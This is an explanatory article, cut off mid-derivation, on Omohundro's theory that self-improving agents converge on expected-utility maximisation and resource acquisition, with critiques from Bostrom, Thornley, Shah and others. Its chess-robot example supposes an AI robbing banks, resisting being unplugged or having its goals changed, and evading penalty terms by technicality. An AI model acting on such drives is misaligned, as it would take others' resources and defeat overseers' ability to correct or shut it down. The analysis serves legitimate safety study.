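# The expected-utility model of self-improving agents that gather resources

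## The model and where it came from

The expected-utility model of self-improving agents is an attempt to use microeconomics to predict how an artificial agent would behave if it could redesign itself. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, proposed it in 2007, when his company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build such agents. The model treats the agent like the ideal consumer or firm in an economics textbook. The agent has preferences, beliefs and limited resources, and it takes whichever action it expects to give the best result by its own measure. Omohundro inferred from this that agents with almost any goal will try to gather more resources, and that they will have no built-in objection to taking other people's.

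Writers on the subject often say that an agent "wants" something when having it would serve the agent's goals. The word is shorthand and implies nothing about feelings.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's recurring example is a chess-playing robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives it the single goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. Its designers wrote nothing into it about money, electricity or its own survival. But its algorithms run on computers, and it would play better with more computing power. Money would buy chess books and pay for tutors. Computing power and money are therefore worth pursuing for the sake of chess. The robot could get them by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and nothing in its goal counts against burglary.

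Over time, Omohundro's chess robot needs more energy and matter to run and build its machines. Most of the energy and matter that exist are in space, so the robot eventually starts building a spaceship. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win any more games once unplugged. In a talk at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008, later published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

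Chess is a useful example because the goal is harmless and doesn't include power or wealth. If the robot ends up robbing banks, the explanation must lie in how the world and goal-seeking work. Omohundro thought the same reasoning would apply to an agent built to prove theorems or bring about world peace.

### Utility, probability and a worked example

Economics would describe the robot's goal with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. For the chess robot, that could be the number of games it wins from now on. A future with 70 wins scores 70, and a future in which somebody melts the robot down tomorrow scores close to zero.

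An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it also needs beliefs, in the form of a probability for each outcome that might follow from each action. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. In symbols, with U for the utility function and P for the agent's probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

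Omohundro (2007), in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described the resulting procedure. The agent lists its possible actions, uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each, computes their expected utilities and takes the action with the highest. It then observes what happened and revises its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Preferences and beliefs stay separate, so learning that a bank has a good alarm changes what the robot expects to happen if it breaks in, but not how much it values winning at chess.

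Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot has time for 100 more games and two possible actions. It can start playing immediately on its present computer, winning 70 games if its opponents are weak and 50 if they are strong, with both equally likely. Or it can first spend the time of 20 games trying to get a second computer. The attempt has a three in four chance of success, and with two computers the robot would win 72 of the remaining 80 games. If the attempt fails, it would win 48 of them, its average rate with one computer.

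EU(play at once) = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60

EU(get a computer first) = 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 48 = 66

So the robot tries to get the computer. Its utility function has no term for computers, and the extra six points consist entirely of expected chess victories. If the attempt had an even chance of success, both actions would have an expected utility of 60, and if the chance were any lower, the robot would do better to just play chess.

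The second computer is a resource, which in this model means anything scarce that an agent can use towards a goal. Omohundro traced all resources back to four basic physical ones: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Getting the computer is an instrumental goal, meaning the robot pursues it because it helps achieve another goal.

In a September 2007 talk (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), Omohundro adapted the old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code. He described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". These systems take in matter, free energy, time and space, and what they produce depends on their utility function. An agent built to seek wealth produces earnings and an altruistic one produces steps towards world peace, but both use the same kinds of resources.

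### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might improve themselves predates Omohundro's use of it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Omohundro quoted the passage in his 2007 talks but ended the quotation just before that condition, though much of what he said next was about it.

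Good's passage describes how capable such machines would become but leaves open what they would do. Omohundro argued that self-improvement would make their behaviour more predictable, even though one might expect a system that keeps rewriting itself to baffle anyone who had understood an earlier version. A self-improving agent, one that can model its own design and change it to serve its goals better, would tend to find and remove its own inefficiencies and inconsistencies. Whatever its initial design, he thought, it would drift towards the rational decision-maker that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described in the 1940s and that economists have used ever since. He liked to point out the irony that this model, nicknamed *Homo economicus*, describes people rather badly and might fit machines much better.

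Omohundro required a self-improving agent to have formal models of its own program, the programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It also had to be able to learn from watching itself run and to change any part of itself. He told a Stanford audience in October 2007 that no such system existed, though he knew of at least five groups working towards one.

He set out the full argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), with the mathematics in an appendix. A more direct version, *The Basic AI Drives*, appeared on his website that November and in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined it as one of five famous AI predictions, alongside the Dartmouth conference, where the field began, and John Searle's Chinese Room paper.

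Omohundro returned to the argument twice. *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) considers agents with limited computing power. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a 2014 journal article, adds that military and economic pressures are pushing developers to build autonomous systems quickly. The publisher's press release for the article had a web address about chess robots causing judgment day. Omohundro (2014) reports in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that the article became the most downloaded in the journal's history.

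Philosophers tend to discuss Nick Bostrom's version of the model. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credited Omohundro with pioneering the idea and restated it as the "instrumental convergence thesis". The thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom extended the idea to agents intelligent enough to see what would help them, whether or not they got that way by rewriting themselves. He also weakened the claim, writing "likely" and "many" where Omohundro, in his talks, was apt to say "will" and "virtually any". Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer from a machine's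 intelligence that it will have sensible or kindly aims, and its instrumental goals become one of the few remaining ways to predict its behavior.

### The argument in five premises

Omohundro presented his case as a run of examples and never numbered its steps. Set out as premises, the part of it that concerns resources goes like this:

1. A self-improving agent comes to choose its actions so as to maximise expected utility.
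2. The expected utility it can reach depends on the resources it holds.
3. More resources would raise that expected utility.
4. The gain from getting more resources exceeds the cost of getting them.
5. Premises 2 to 4 hold for most of the goals that an agent might have.

Conclusion: most self-improving agents will try to gather more resources, whatever their goals are.

Premise 1 connects the agent to the mathematics. Omohundro argued that an agent that departs from expected-utility reasoning can lose resources and gain nothing in return, and that a self-improving agent has both the motive and the means to correct such flaws. He based premise 2 on physics, since every computation and movement uses some space, time, matter or free energy.

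Omohundro usually combined premises 3 and 5, which are separate claims, in one sentence. For example, he told the Singularity Summit that for almost any goal, having more of these resources makes it possible to achieve the goal better. But a chess robot could satisfy premise 3 while most other agents did not, and then the conclusion would apply to chess robots but not to most agents. He once stated the claim conditionally, saying that his predictions apply to an agent if having more resources improves its goals.

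He stated premise 4 least often. In the example of the second computer, whether it held depended on the odds of success. The computer would have been useful to the robot whatever the odds, but it was worth pursuing only if the chance of getting it was better than even. Bostrom was more explicit about this premise. He wrote that agents may often find that gathering more resources is not worthwhile if they lack easy ways to acquire them or the technology to turn raw materials into something useful, and that the same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors.

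### The drives, and what can outweigh them

In 2007 Omohundro named four "drives", one of which is gathering resources. He used the word for an instrumental goal that most agents will have unless something in their goals counteracts it.

The efficiency drive is the tendency to get more out of the resources an agent already has. For the chess robot, this means improvements like faster search algorithms and better data compression. The self-preservation drive is the tendency to resist damage, theft and being switched off. It also protects the utility function. The robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because dividing its time between two games would make it win less at chess. The acquisition drive is the one in the numbered argument, and Omohundro called it the source of most of the frightening scenarios. The creativity drive is the search for new subgoals that would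 raise utility. Omohundro was fond of this drive and hoped it might produce something like music or poetry.

The list of drives varied somewhat between versions. *The Basic AI Drives* treats an agent's tendency to model itself separately from its tendency to make its goals explicit. Omohundro's 2013 grouping has a heading for self-improvement but no longer has one for creativity.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might sometimes resist, and the theory contains no such urge. He observed that people in modern societies file tax returns because failing to do so would interfere with almost everything else they care about, but we would not normally say they have a drive to file taxes. The chess robot's interest in bank robbery likewise results from a calculation, and will change if the numbers in that calculation change.

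Those numbers include the agent's own goals. Omohundro said in 2007 that agents need not follow a drive that their explicit goals contradict, but that holding back leaves them economically worse off. Suppose the chess robot can get the second computer only by stealing it, and its designers have added a term to the utility function that subtracts 10 points for any attempted theft. Going after the computer now has an expected utility of 56 instead of 66, so the robot plays at once for 60 and gives up six expected wins. If the penalty were only 5 points, going after the computer would have an expected utility of 61, and the robot would still attempt the theft.

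A penalty of this kind discourages only the specific act it covers. Omohundro imagined designers trying to stop the robot from robbing people at cash machines by giving it low utility whenever it is within ten feet of one. The extra money would still help it win at chess, so the robot might stand ten feet away and rob people there.

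## Why a self-improving agent is modelled as an expected utility maximiser

The chess robot decides whether to go after a second computer by comparing expected utilities. Premise 1 of the argument is that any self-improving agent will come to make all its decisions this way, however its designers built it. This isn't obvious, because a chess program might consist of neural networks or hand-written rules, with no utility function in the code. Omohundro uses a family of theorems at the foundations of economics to argue that it would still end up behaving as if it had one.

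### The representation theorems

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the oldest of these theorems in 1944. It concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each, like a bet on a roulette wheel. The agent starts out with no utility function, only preferences between lotteries. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four conditions, or axioms, that those preferences have to meet:

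- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to a gamble at the same odds between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

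An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does.

Continuity makes it possible to assign numbers to outcomes. Suppose the chess robot prefers winning a tournament to coming second, and coming second to going to the scrapyard. Let winning have a utility of 1 and the scrapyard a utility of 0. Continuity means that there is some chance of winning at which the robot is indifferent between second place for certain and a gamble between winning and the scrapyard. If that chance is 90 per cent, second place has a utility of 0.9. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, but choosing them determines all the other utilities.

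Few real decisions come with known odds. In a horse race, for example, people can reasonably disagree about a horse's chances. Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in 1954. He considered an agent with preferences between actions whose results depend on facts it doesn't know, and from those preferences alone he derived both a utility function and a set of probabilities. If the agent would rather bet on one horse than another for the same prize, it must think the first horse more likely to win. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler derivation in 1963. In their version, the prizes in the horse race are spins of a roulette wheel, whose known odds provide a scale for measuring the agent's beliefs about the horses. They assumed the axioms above and that the agent ranks the prizes in the same order whichever horse wins. They too concluded that the agent behaves as if it had a utility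 function and probabilities and maximised expected utility.

An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but it need not calculate anything. The axioms put no limit on what it values, and they don't explain why a machine would satisfy them.

### Vulnerabilities

Omohundro acknowledged this last problem at the Singularity Summit. He said it was hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history would obey a particular list of axioms, and that it would be better to show that breaking them harms the system. So he rebuilt the theory around vulnerabilities, which are patterns of preference or belief that make an agent lose resources without gaining anything it values.

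His simplest example is a man who prefers being in San Francisco to being in Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose that each trip uses 10 units of fuel and that he always thinks the next city is worth the drive. After three trips he is back in Palo Alto with 30 fewer units of fuel and still wants to go to San Francisco, so he would use up a stock of 300 units in ten laps.

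An agent's beliefs can also make it vulnerable. Suppose an agent thinks that each of the two horses in a race has a 60 per cent chance of winning. It then values a ticket that pays 100 units if a given horse wins at 60 units. If a bookmaker sells it a ticket on each horse at that price, the agent spends 120 units and collects 100 whichever horse wins. Omohundro called such arrangements Dutch bets. He claimed that an agent must behave as a rational economic agent if it is free of vulnerabilities, whether its choices involve certain outcomes, known odds or its own estimates.

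Animals have many vulnerabilities because natural selection removes only those that something is already exploiting. Omohundro recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. The bird's ancestors hadn't lived among shiny bumpers, so natural selection had never removed the flaw. If bumpers had been everywhere, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Competition between people has a similar effect, because an opponent who spots an irrational habit will make money from it until it stops, but it too works only on weaknesses that are already being exploited.

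A self-improving agent could inspect its own design and find weaknesses before they cause it any loss. Omohundro expected it to look for every possible vulnerability and fix it if the repair was "not too expensive in terms of resources". Such an agent would therefore come much closer to the economists' model than any animal has.

In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) added an argument that doesn't depend on self-improvement. He pointed to the control software of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, which must decide which incoming rockets to shoot at. An interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each and can fail, and many rockets are so inaccurate that they will land harmlessly in a field. Suppose, with invented figures, that an interception works nine times in ten and that a direct hit would do $10 million of damage. Shooting at a rocket with a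 2 per cent chance of a hit prevents $180,000 of damage on average, which justifies the $100,000 cost. At a 1 per cent chance it prevents only $90,000, so the system should not shoot. Designers with lives at stake want these trade-offs to be consistent, so Omohundro expected them to build systems that maximise expected utility. The argument is convincing for missile defence, where somebody has already decided what counts as damage and how much it matters, but less so for a machine without such a well-defined job.

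### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley objects that none of the theorems connects exploitation to expected utility in the way the argument needs. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms and do not involve lost resources. The theorems on Dutch bets do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, and an agent with coherent beliefs could still have circular preferences and waste resources acting on them. The often-cited complete class theorem does rule out policies that are worse than some alternative in certain circumstances and better in none, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

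Omohundro tried to fill this gap in the appendix to his 2007 paper by deriving the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked both completeness and continuity. Omohundro showed that preferences without vulnerabilities aren't circular, and concluded that they rank all outcomes in a single order. This doesn't follow, because an agent might neither prefer one of two outcomes to the other nor be indifferent between them.

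Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. But you may well still prefer neither with the dollar added, in which case you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal utility, and the extra dollar would then make the egg better.

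An agent with gaps of this kind can lose money through a series of trades, but it can avoid this. Say you hold the egg and a dollar, and somebody offers you the album for both. You don't prefer what you have, so you might agree. If he then offers you the egg alone for the album, you might agree again, and you would have lost a dollar for nothing. You could have refused either swap without going against your preferences. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you would refuse the egg alone because you had already given up the egg and the dollar. He shows that an agent can always follow the policy without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last of them. Such an agent never loses the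 dollar, even though it isn't an expected utility maximiser.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson had already defended completeness in a different way. He accepts that the egg and the album would make a poor swindle, because the victim might keep the album. But he holds that paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational, and that a series of choices can't be irrational unless something is wrong with one of the choices or with the preferences and beliefs behind them. Neither swap goes against a preference, so he concludes that the fault lies in the gap in the preferences. He also assumes that only the options still open to you should affect your choice. Thornley's policy breaks that rule, since it makes the second swap depend on what you gave up in the first.

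Gustafsson asks which preferences are rational, and says explicitly that his argument against circular preferences isn't meant to show that they are likely to do any harm. Omohundro's argument does depend on harm, because he expects an agent to repair its preferences to save resources. If the agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down, it has little economic reason to get rid of the gaps in its preferences. Thornley's objection therefore succeeds against Omohundro's argument even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

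Circular preferences are harder to defend. In a comment on Thornley's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem about them. Write A(x, y) for the amount that an agent in situation x would pay to move to situation y, with a negative number if it would have to be paid. Suppose that no round trip exists on which its payments add up to more than zero. Then:

if A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0

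If A(z, x) were zero or more, whoever collected the payments would make money on the trip from x to y to z and back to x. The driver fails this test because he pays 10 units on every leg. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out circles and doesn't produce a utility function. The theorem also assumes completeness, because A assigns a payment to every possible move.

Planning ahead does not always protect the driver. If he knows that he will get only one lap, he can stop in San Francisco, because going on to Berkeley would end with him back in Palo Alto and poorer. But Gustafsson describes a sequence of offers that costs even an agent with perfect foresight money. Suppose the driver is in Palo Alto and can pay a small fee to stay there for good. If he refuses, someone will offer him a free lift to Berkeley, and if he refuses that, a free lift to San Francisco. He knows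 he would accept the lift to San Francisco, so at the second offer he would be choosing between Berkeley and San Francisco, and he would take Berkeley. The first offer is therefore a choice between Berkeley and Palo Alto minus the fee. He prefers Palo Alto even with the fee, so he pays, although he could have stayed for free by refusing all three offers.

The case for continuity is weaker, and Gustafsson describes his own argument for it as almost a money pump. An agent might refuse to accept any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome, and so pay a penny to reduce that risk to zero from one in a million, or even from one in a trillion. That may be foolish, but in return the agent gets something it wants, which is to face no risk of that outcome.

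These gaps matter less for resource gathering than they might seem to. Suppose the chess robot also plays checkers and has no view on how many checkers wins a chess win is worth. It still prefers 80 wins at each game to 70 at each, so it has a reason to get a computer that would improve its play at both. But it can't compare 70 wins at each game with 80 at chess and 60 at checkers. If it could get the computer only by giving up checkers practice, the theory wouldn't predict what it would do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore assumes only that the agent is minimally rational about means and ends, which is a much weaker assumption than expected utility maximisation, and argues that this is enough for some predictions about its instrumental goals.

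### A utility function for any behaviour

The model can also be made to fit any behaviour, as Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of everything that happens after a machine is switched on, and 0 to every other history. Whatever the machine did, it maximised this function perfectly. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser, and so is a robot that robs banks. If the utility function can be about anything, we can't predict whether an agent will gather resources just from knowing that it has one.

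The same reasoning applies to the driver, who wastes no fuel if he values driving round the Bay. Omohundro counts a loss as a vulnerability only if it brings no benefit by the agent's own values, so an observer has to know what the driver values before deciding whether he has a vulnerability. Calling the 30 units a loss assumes that he would rather have kept them for something else. The argument therefore shows at most that an agent that already has a use for resources would do well not to waste them, and it can't establish that any other agent would want them.

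The natural reply is to restrict what a utility function can depend on. A set of slides by Omohundro states such a restriction explicitly. It lists four theorems, including one that rational systems will seek more resources. The theorems assume that the agent's mind is separate from its environment, that its utility depends on the environment, that changing itself lowers its utility, and that its actions are effective but also lower its utility. Under these assumptions, the driver who goes in circles can't value the driving for its own sake. Each lap leaves him in the same place with less fuel, so he gains nothing unless he values having an empty tank. The model then makes substantive predictions, but only because Omohundro has assumed something about the agent's goal that the representation theorems don't provide.

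Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied to Shah in an essay arguing that these theorems do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A machine that already has rough and conflicting aims for the world can often achieve more by making them coherent. But it needs some such aims to begin with, and Shah said in his exchange with Thornley that anyone worried about AI has to argue separately that it will have them. He thought there were plausible arguments for this. It is easy to show that the chess robot has a goal, because its designers gave it one.

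### When a repair is worth making

Even an agent with clear goals might not remove all its inconsistencies. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. An inconsistency that could be exploited in some possible situation may never cause the agent a loss in practice, and repairing it takes resources.

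Suppose that removing the driver's circular preference would take 500 units' worth of computing. Since he loses 30 units a lap, the repair would be worthwhile only if he expected to drive at least 17 laps without it. If there were only a one in a hundred chance of his ever starting to circle, and he would run out of fuel after losing 300 units, the expected loss would be 3 units. To maximise expected utility, he should then leave the flaw alone, because repairing it would use 500 units to avoid an expected loss of 3.

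He might also keep his preferences and adopt a rule against driving the same loop twice, which would limit his losses to 30 units. If he did decide to repair his preferences, he would have to choose which to give up. Reversing his preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley would make Berkeley his favourite city, while reversing his preference for San Francisco over Palo Alto would make Palo Alto his favourite. The vulnerability argument gives him a reason to break the circle, but not to break it at any particular point. So even if every self-improving agent ended up with a utility function, we couldn't predict which one.

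Advanced AI systems will probably avoid the more obvious kinds of exploitation. Developers work hard to make their systems competent and drop the ones that fail, and a system that anyone could trick out of its money wouldn't be very competent. But this pressure works much as evolution worked on the bird. It removes flaws that show up in training and use, and it may leave others for as long as they do no damage. People and companies get a great deal done despite many inconsistencies. Omohundro's self-improver, by contrast, searches for flaws in advance, but it still has to decide how much effort to put into the search.

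### Rationality on a limited budget

No physical agent could maximise expected utility exactly except in very small problems. Omohundro wrote out the full procedure for an agent that receives one sensation and takes one action at each time step, up to a final step N. At step t, the rational action is the one that maximises

sum over all possible later sensations of U(S1, ..., SN) × P(S1, ..., SN, given A1, ..., AN)

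Here S1 to SN are the agent's sensations, A1 to AN are its actions, U is the utility of a whole sequence of sensations, and P is the probability of that sequence. The agent assumes that it will keep choosing rationally at every later step. A straightforward calculation goes through every combination of sensations and actions. With S possible sensations and A possible actions at each step, it takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations.

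For ten sensations, ten actions and ten time steps, that comes to 10 × 10^10 × 10^10, or 10^21 operations. A computer performing a billion operations a second would need about 32,000 years. With twenty time steps, the number rises to 2 × 10^41. Ten possible sensations is also very few, since even a cheap camera can take far more than ten different pictures.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) concludes that expected utility theory confines AI systems to "small worlds", narrow applications in which worries about misaligned AI may be less urgent. That would follow if a system had to apply the theory exactly, but Omohundro thought an approximation would be enough. He tried to define the best one available to an agent with limited computing power.

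He called the result a rationally-shaped system. Imagine a perfectly rational shaper choosing from a class C of machines that are limited in memory, speed or other ways. Each machine has an internal state, a rule for updating that state when a new sensation arrives, and a rule for choosing an action in each state. The shaper picks the machine in C that maximises

sum over all sensation sequences of U(S1, ..., SN) × P(S1, ..., SN, given the machine's actions)

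The utility function U and the beliefs P belong to the shaper, so the machine doesn't need its own. In Omohundro's account, evolution shapes animals, markets shape companies and researchers shape AI systems. A self-improving agent shapes its own later versions.

The best machine becomes more sophisticated as the limits loosen. With hardly any computing power, it can only take the same action every time. If there is food at the left end of a line and an electric shock at the right end, always moving left is the perfect strategy. A slightly better machine responds directly to its senses. On a grid with food in the middle and shocks around the edge, it only has to sense which side of the middle it is on and step towards the food. Omohundro's biological example is *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with 4,377 genes.

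If the shaper doesn't know everything about the environment, the machine will have to learn. Omohundro illustrated this with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. The machine should try both for a while and then stick to the one it believes is better, and it can use a set of formulas called Gittins indices to decide when to switch. When the environment could be any of many complicated worlds, the machine may not have room to store a ready-made strategy for each. It can instead use what Omohundro called deliberation, which means storing compressed models of the worlds, finding out which one it is in and then working out what to do.

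With still more computing power, the machine can reason about its own reasoning and decide what to learn, how long to think and which tasks to delegate. The self-improving system comes next, and the fully rational system comes last. A fully rational system would not need to improve itself because it would already be making the best possible choices.

In his slides, Omohundro conjectures that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind that their computing resources allow. This more modest form of premise 1 is easier to believe than the claim that they remove every vulnerability, but he gives no proof.

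The conjecture also allows for designers to interfere. Omohundro maintained that rationally-shaped systems would still have all the problematic drives once they were powerful enough, and that weaker ones would try to gain resources until they could act on those drives. But in his slides he also proposed making systems safer through "controlled irrationality", for instance by building them to run only on specified hardware and use only specified resources. Designers who did this would exclude the resource gatherers from class C. The restriction would also have to apply to the machine's later versions, because a version free to use more hardware could often serve the same goal better.

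## How resources are turned into utility

Extra hardware can help a machine achieve its goal, but how much it helps depends on what the machine already has and how well it uses its hardware. Omohundro moved quickly from premise 2, that an agent's expected utility depends on its resources, to premise 3, that more resources would raise it. This step needs an assumption that he didn't always state.

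### The four basic resources

An agent can use a given portion of space, time, matter or free energy for only one activity at a time, so it must divide these resources among its activities. It can reuse space and matter. The chess robot, for example, can overwrite a block of memory it no longer needs, or melt down an old arm to make a new one. Time and free energy can be used only once. The electricity that runs the robot's processor ends up as waste heat, which contains the same amount of energy but can do little further work. This is why the list includes free energy rather than energy, which never runs out.

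An agent can often save one resource by using more of another. Storing results, for instance, uses memory but saves time. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that finds the 30th number by calculating the 29th and 28th separately, and each of those in the same way, does 832,039 additions because it recalculates the same smaller numbers many times. If it stored each number the first time, it would need 28 additions and enough memory for 30 numbers.

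In a Stanford talk, Omohundro described this trade-off as a curve of program size against average running time. The most straightforward program for a task lies somewhere in the middle. Compressing the code makes the program smaller but slower, because it has to unpack itself as it runs. A larger program can run faster by including separately optimised code for different cases and stored answers to the most common questions. At the extreme, the program is a lookup table that holds every answer and calculates nothing. For chess, such a table would need an entry for every legal position, far more than any computer could store.

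Time can also be exchanged for free energy. A car that travels at half the speed uses about a quarter as much energy to overcome air resistance over the same distance. Computers can also waste less energy if they run slowly.

These exchanges let the robot value one resource in terms of another. If the chess robot would gain 0.4 wins from one more second per move and 0.1 wins from one more gigabyte of memory, it should be willing to give up nearly four gigabytes for the second. Human societies also have such exchange rates, and use money as a common medium. The robot can use money to buy whichever of the four physical resources it is shortest of, so money is useful to it even though it isn't a physical resource itself.

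### The best that an agent can do with what it holds

To say how much resources are worth to an agent, we need a function that connects them to its utility. Let R stand for the amounts of the four resources that the agent holds. The resource-utility curve is then

V(R) = the highest EU(plan) among all plans that need no more than R

Suppose the chess robot is about to play 100 games and its only scarce resource is electricity. Each computer it runs during the games uses 10 units. It expects to win 60 games with one computer, 90 with two and 95 with three, and a fourth would make no difference. V is therefore 60 with 10 units of electricity, 90 with 20, and 95 with 30 or more. V describes what the robot could achieve with its electricity if it chose the best plan, and a badly designed robot might achieve less.

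Economists use almost the same function to describe shoppers. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, set out the consumer's problem like this:

maximise u(x), subject to p · x ≤ w

Here x is a list of quantities of goods, u(x) is the utility of consuming them, p is the list of prices and w is the consumer's wealth. The total cost of the goods, p · x, can't exceed w. The indirect utility function, v(p, w), gives the highest utility the consumer can afford. It is called "indirect" because consumers value money only for what it buys. Border (2020), in *Demand Theory 2*, classes it as an optimal value function, which gives the best result attainable under a constraint. V(R) is a function of the same type.

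The laws of physics and the robot's own technology limit what it can achieve, much as prices limit what a shopper can buy. A better chess algorithm lets the robot achieve more with the same R, roughly as a fall in prices lets a shopper buy more with the same budget. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economic model of an AI in a world of human resource owners, an agent's utility depends on the resources it holds and on a separate number for its production technology. The model assumes that the AI's utility never falls as its resources increase.

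### Never worse and always better

That assumption follows from free disposal, which means that an agent can leave surplus resources unused at no cost. Take some holdings R, and larger holdings R′ that contain at least as much of every resource. Any plan that the agent could carry out with R it could also carry out with R′, by doing exactly the same thing and leaving the rest alone. The plans available with R′ therefore include all the plans available with R, and perhaps some others. The best plan on the longer list can't be worse than the best on the shorter one, so

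V(R′) ≥ V(R)

In his 2012 paper, Omohundro gave this reason for thinking that utility never falls as resources grow, and said that the drives arise from this relationship. But the proof allows V(R′) and V(R) to be equal. The chess robot wins 90 games with either 20 or 25 units of electricity, because the extra five units aren't enough to run another computer. Beyond 30 units, no amount of electricity would win it another game. The proof also holds for an agent that is indifferent between all possible outcomes, and such an agent would have no use for resources.

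So "more resources never make the agent worse off" and "more resources always make the agent better off" are different claims, and the acquisition argument needs something close to the stronger one. Getting resources usually costs something. If C is that cost in units of expected utility, the agent gains by going from R to R′ only if

V(R′) − V(R) > C

Where V is flat, the left side is zero, so any positive cost makes the agent stay as it is. Free disposal gives the agent a reason not to object to being given resources for free, but no reason to act to get them.

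In consumer theory, according to a theorem in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, indirect utility never falls as wealth rises, but it is certain to rise only if all prices are positive and the consumer's preferences are "locally non-satiated". This means that for any basket of goods there is another basket, as similar to it as you like, that the consumer prefers. Lee, in *Micro I Notes*, remarks that this condition rules out bliss points, which are baskets that the consumer would not change in any way.

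Local non-satiation ensures that extra money makes a shopper better off, provided that shops sell goods in quantities as small as she likes. Suppose she has chosen the best basket she can afford and then finds another dollar. Every basket close enough to hers is now within her budget. By local non-satiation, she prefers one of those baskets to the one she has, so the extra dollar makes her better off.

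Premise 3 needs a similar assumption about artificial agents: whatever an agent's best plan is, slightly more resources would make a better one possible. Whether this holds depends partly on the agent's goal. In *Minds Making Minds*, a set of slides, Omohundro (2011) gave the chess robot a utility function equal to the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. That robot can always increase its utility by winning another game, but a robot that cares only about its next 100 games can't do better than win them all, so its utility levels off. Omohundro (2013) was careful to write that more resources can "usually" bring better outcomes. That claim depends on the world and on agents' goals, so free disposal can't establish it.

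### Dividing resources between parts

V(R) assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it has, which means dividing its resources well between its own parts. Omohundro began with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, S, and have to finish as quickly as possible. If the first program gets s units of memory, the second gets S − s. Utility is minus the total running time:

U(s) = −T1(s) − T2(S − s)

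T1 and T2 are the running times of the two programs. At the best split, moving a tiny amount of memory from one program to the other makes no difference to the total, so the derivative of U is zero:

−T1′(s) = −T2′(S − s)

Each side is the amount of time that one of the programs would save if it had slightly more memory. Omohundro's agent therefore divides the memory so that both programs have the same marginal speedup. If another megabyte would save the first program three seconds but the second only one, moving a megabyte from the second to the first would reduce the total time by about two seconds. The agent can keep moving memory until doing so no longer saves time. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure is the same on both sides.

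The same reasoning works for any number of parts. Let F(r1, ..., rn) be the expected utility when the parts receive amounts r1 to rn of some resource, which have to add up to R. The standard method for such problems is to introduce a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

F(r1, ..., rn) + λ × (R − r1 − ... − rn)

Setting the derivative with respect to each amount to zero gives

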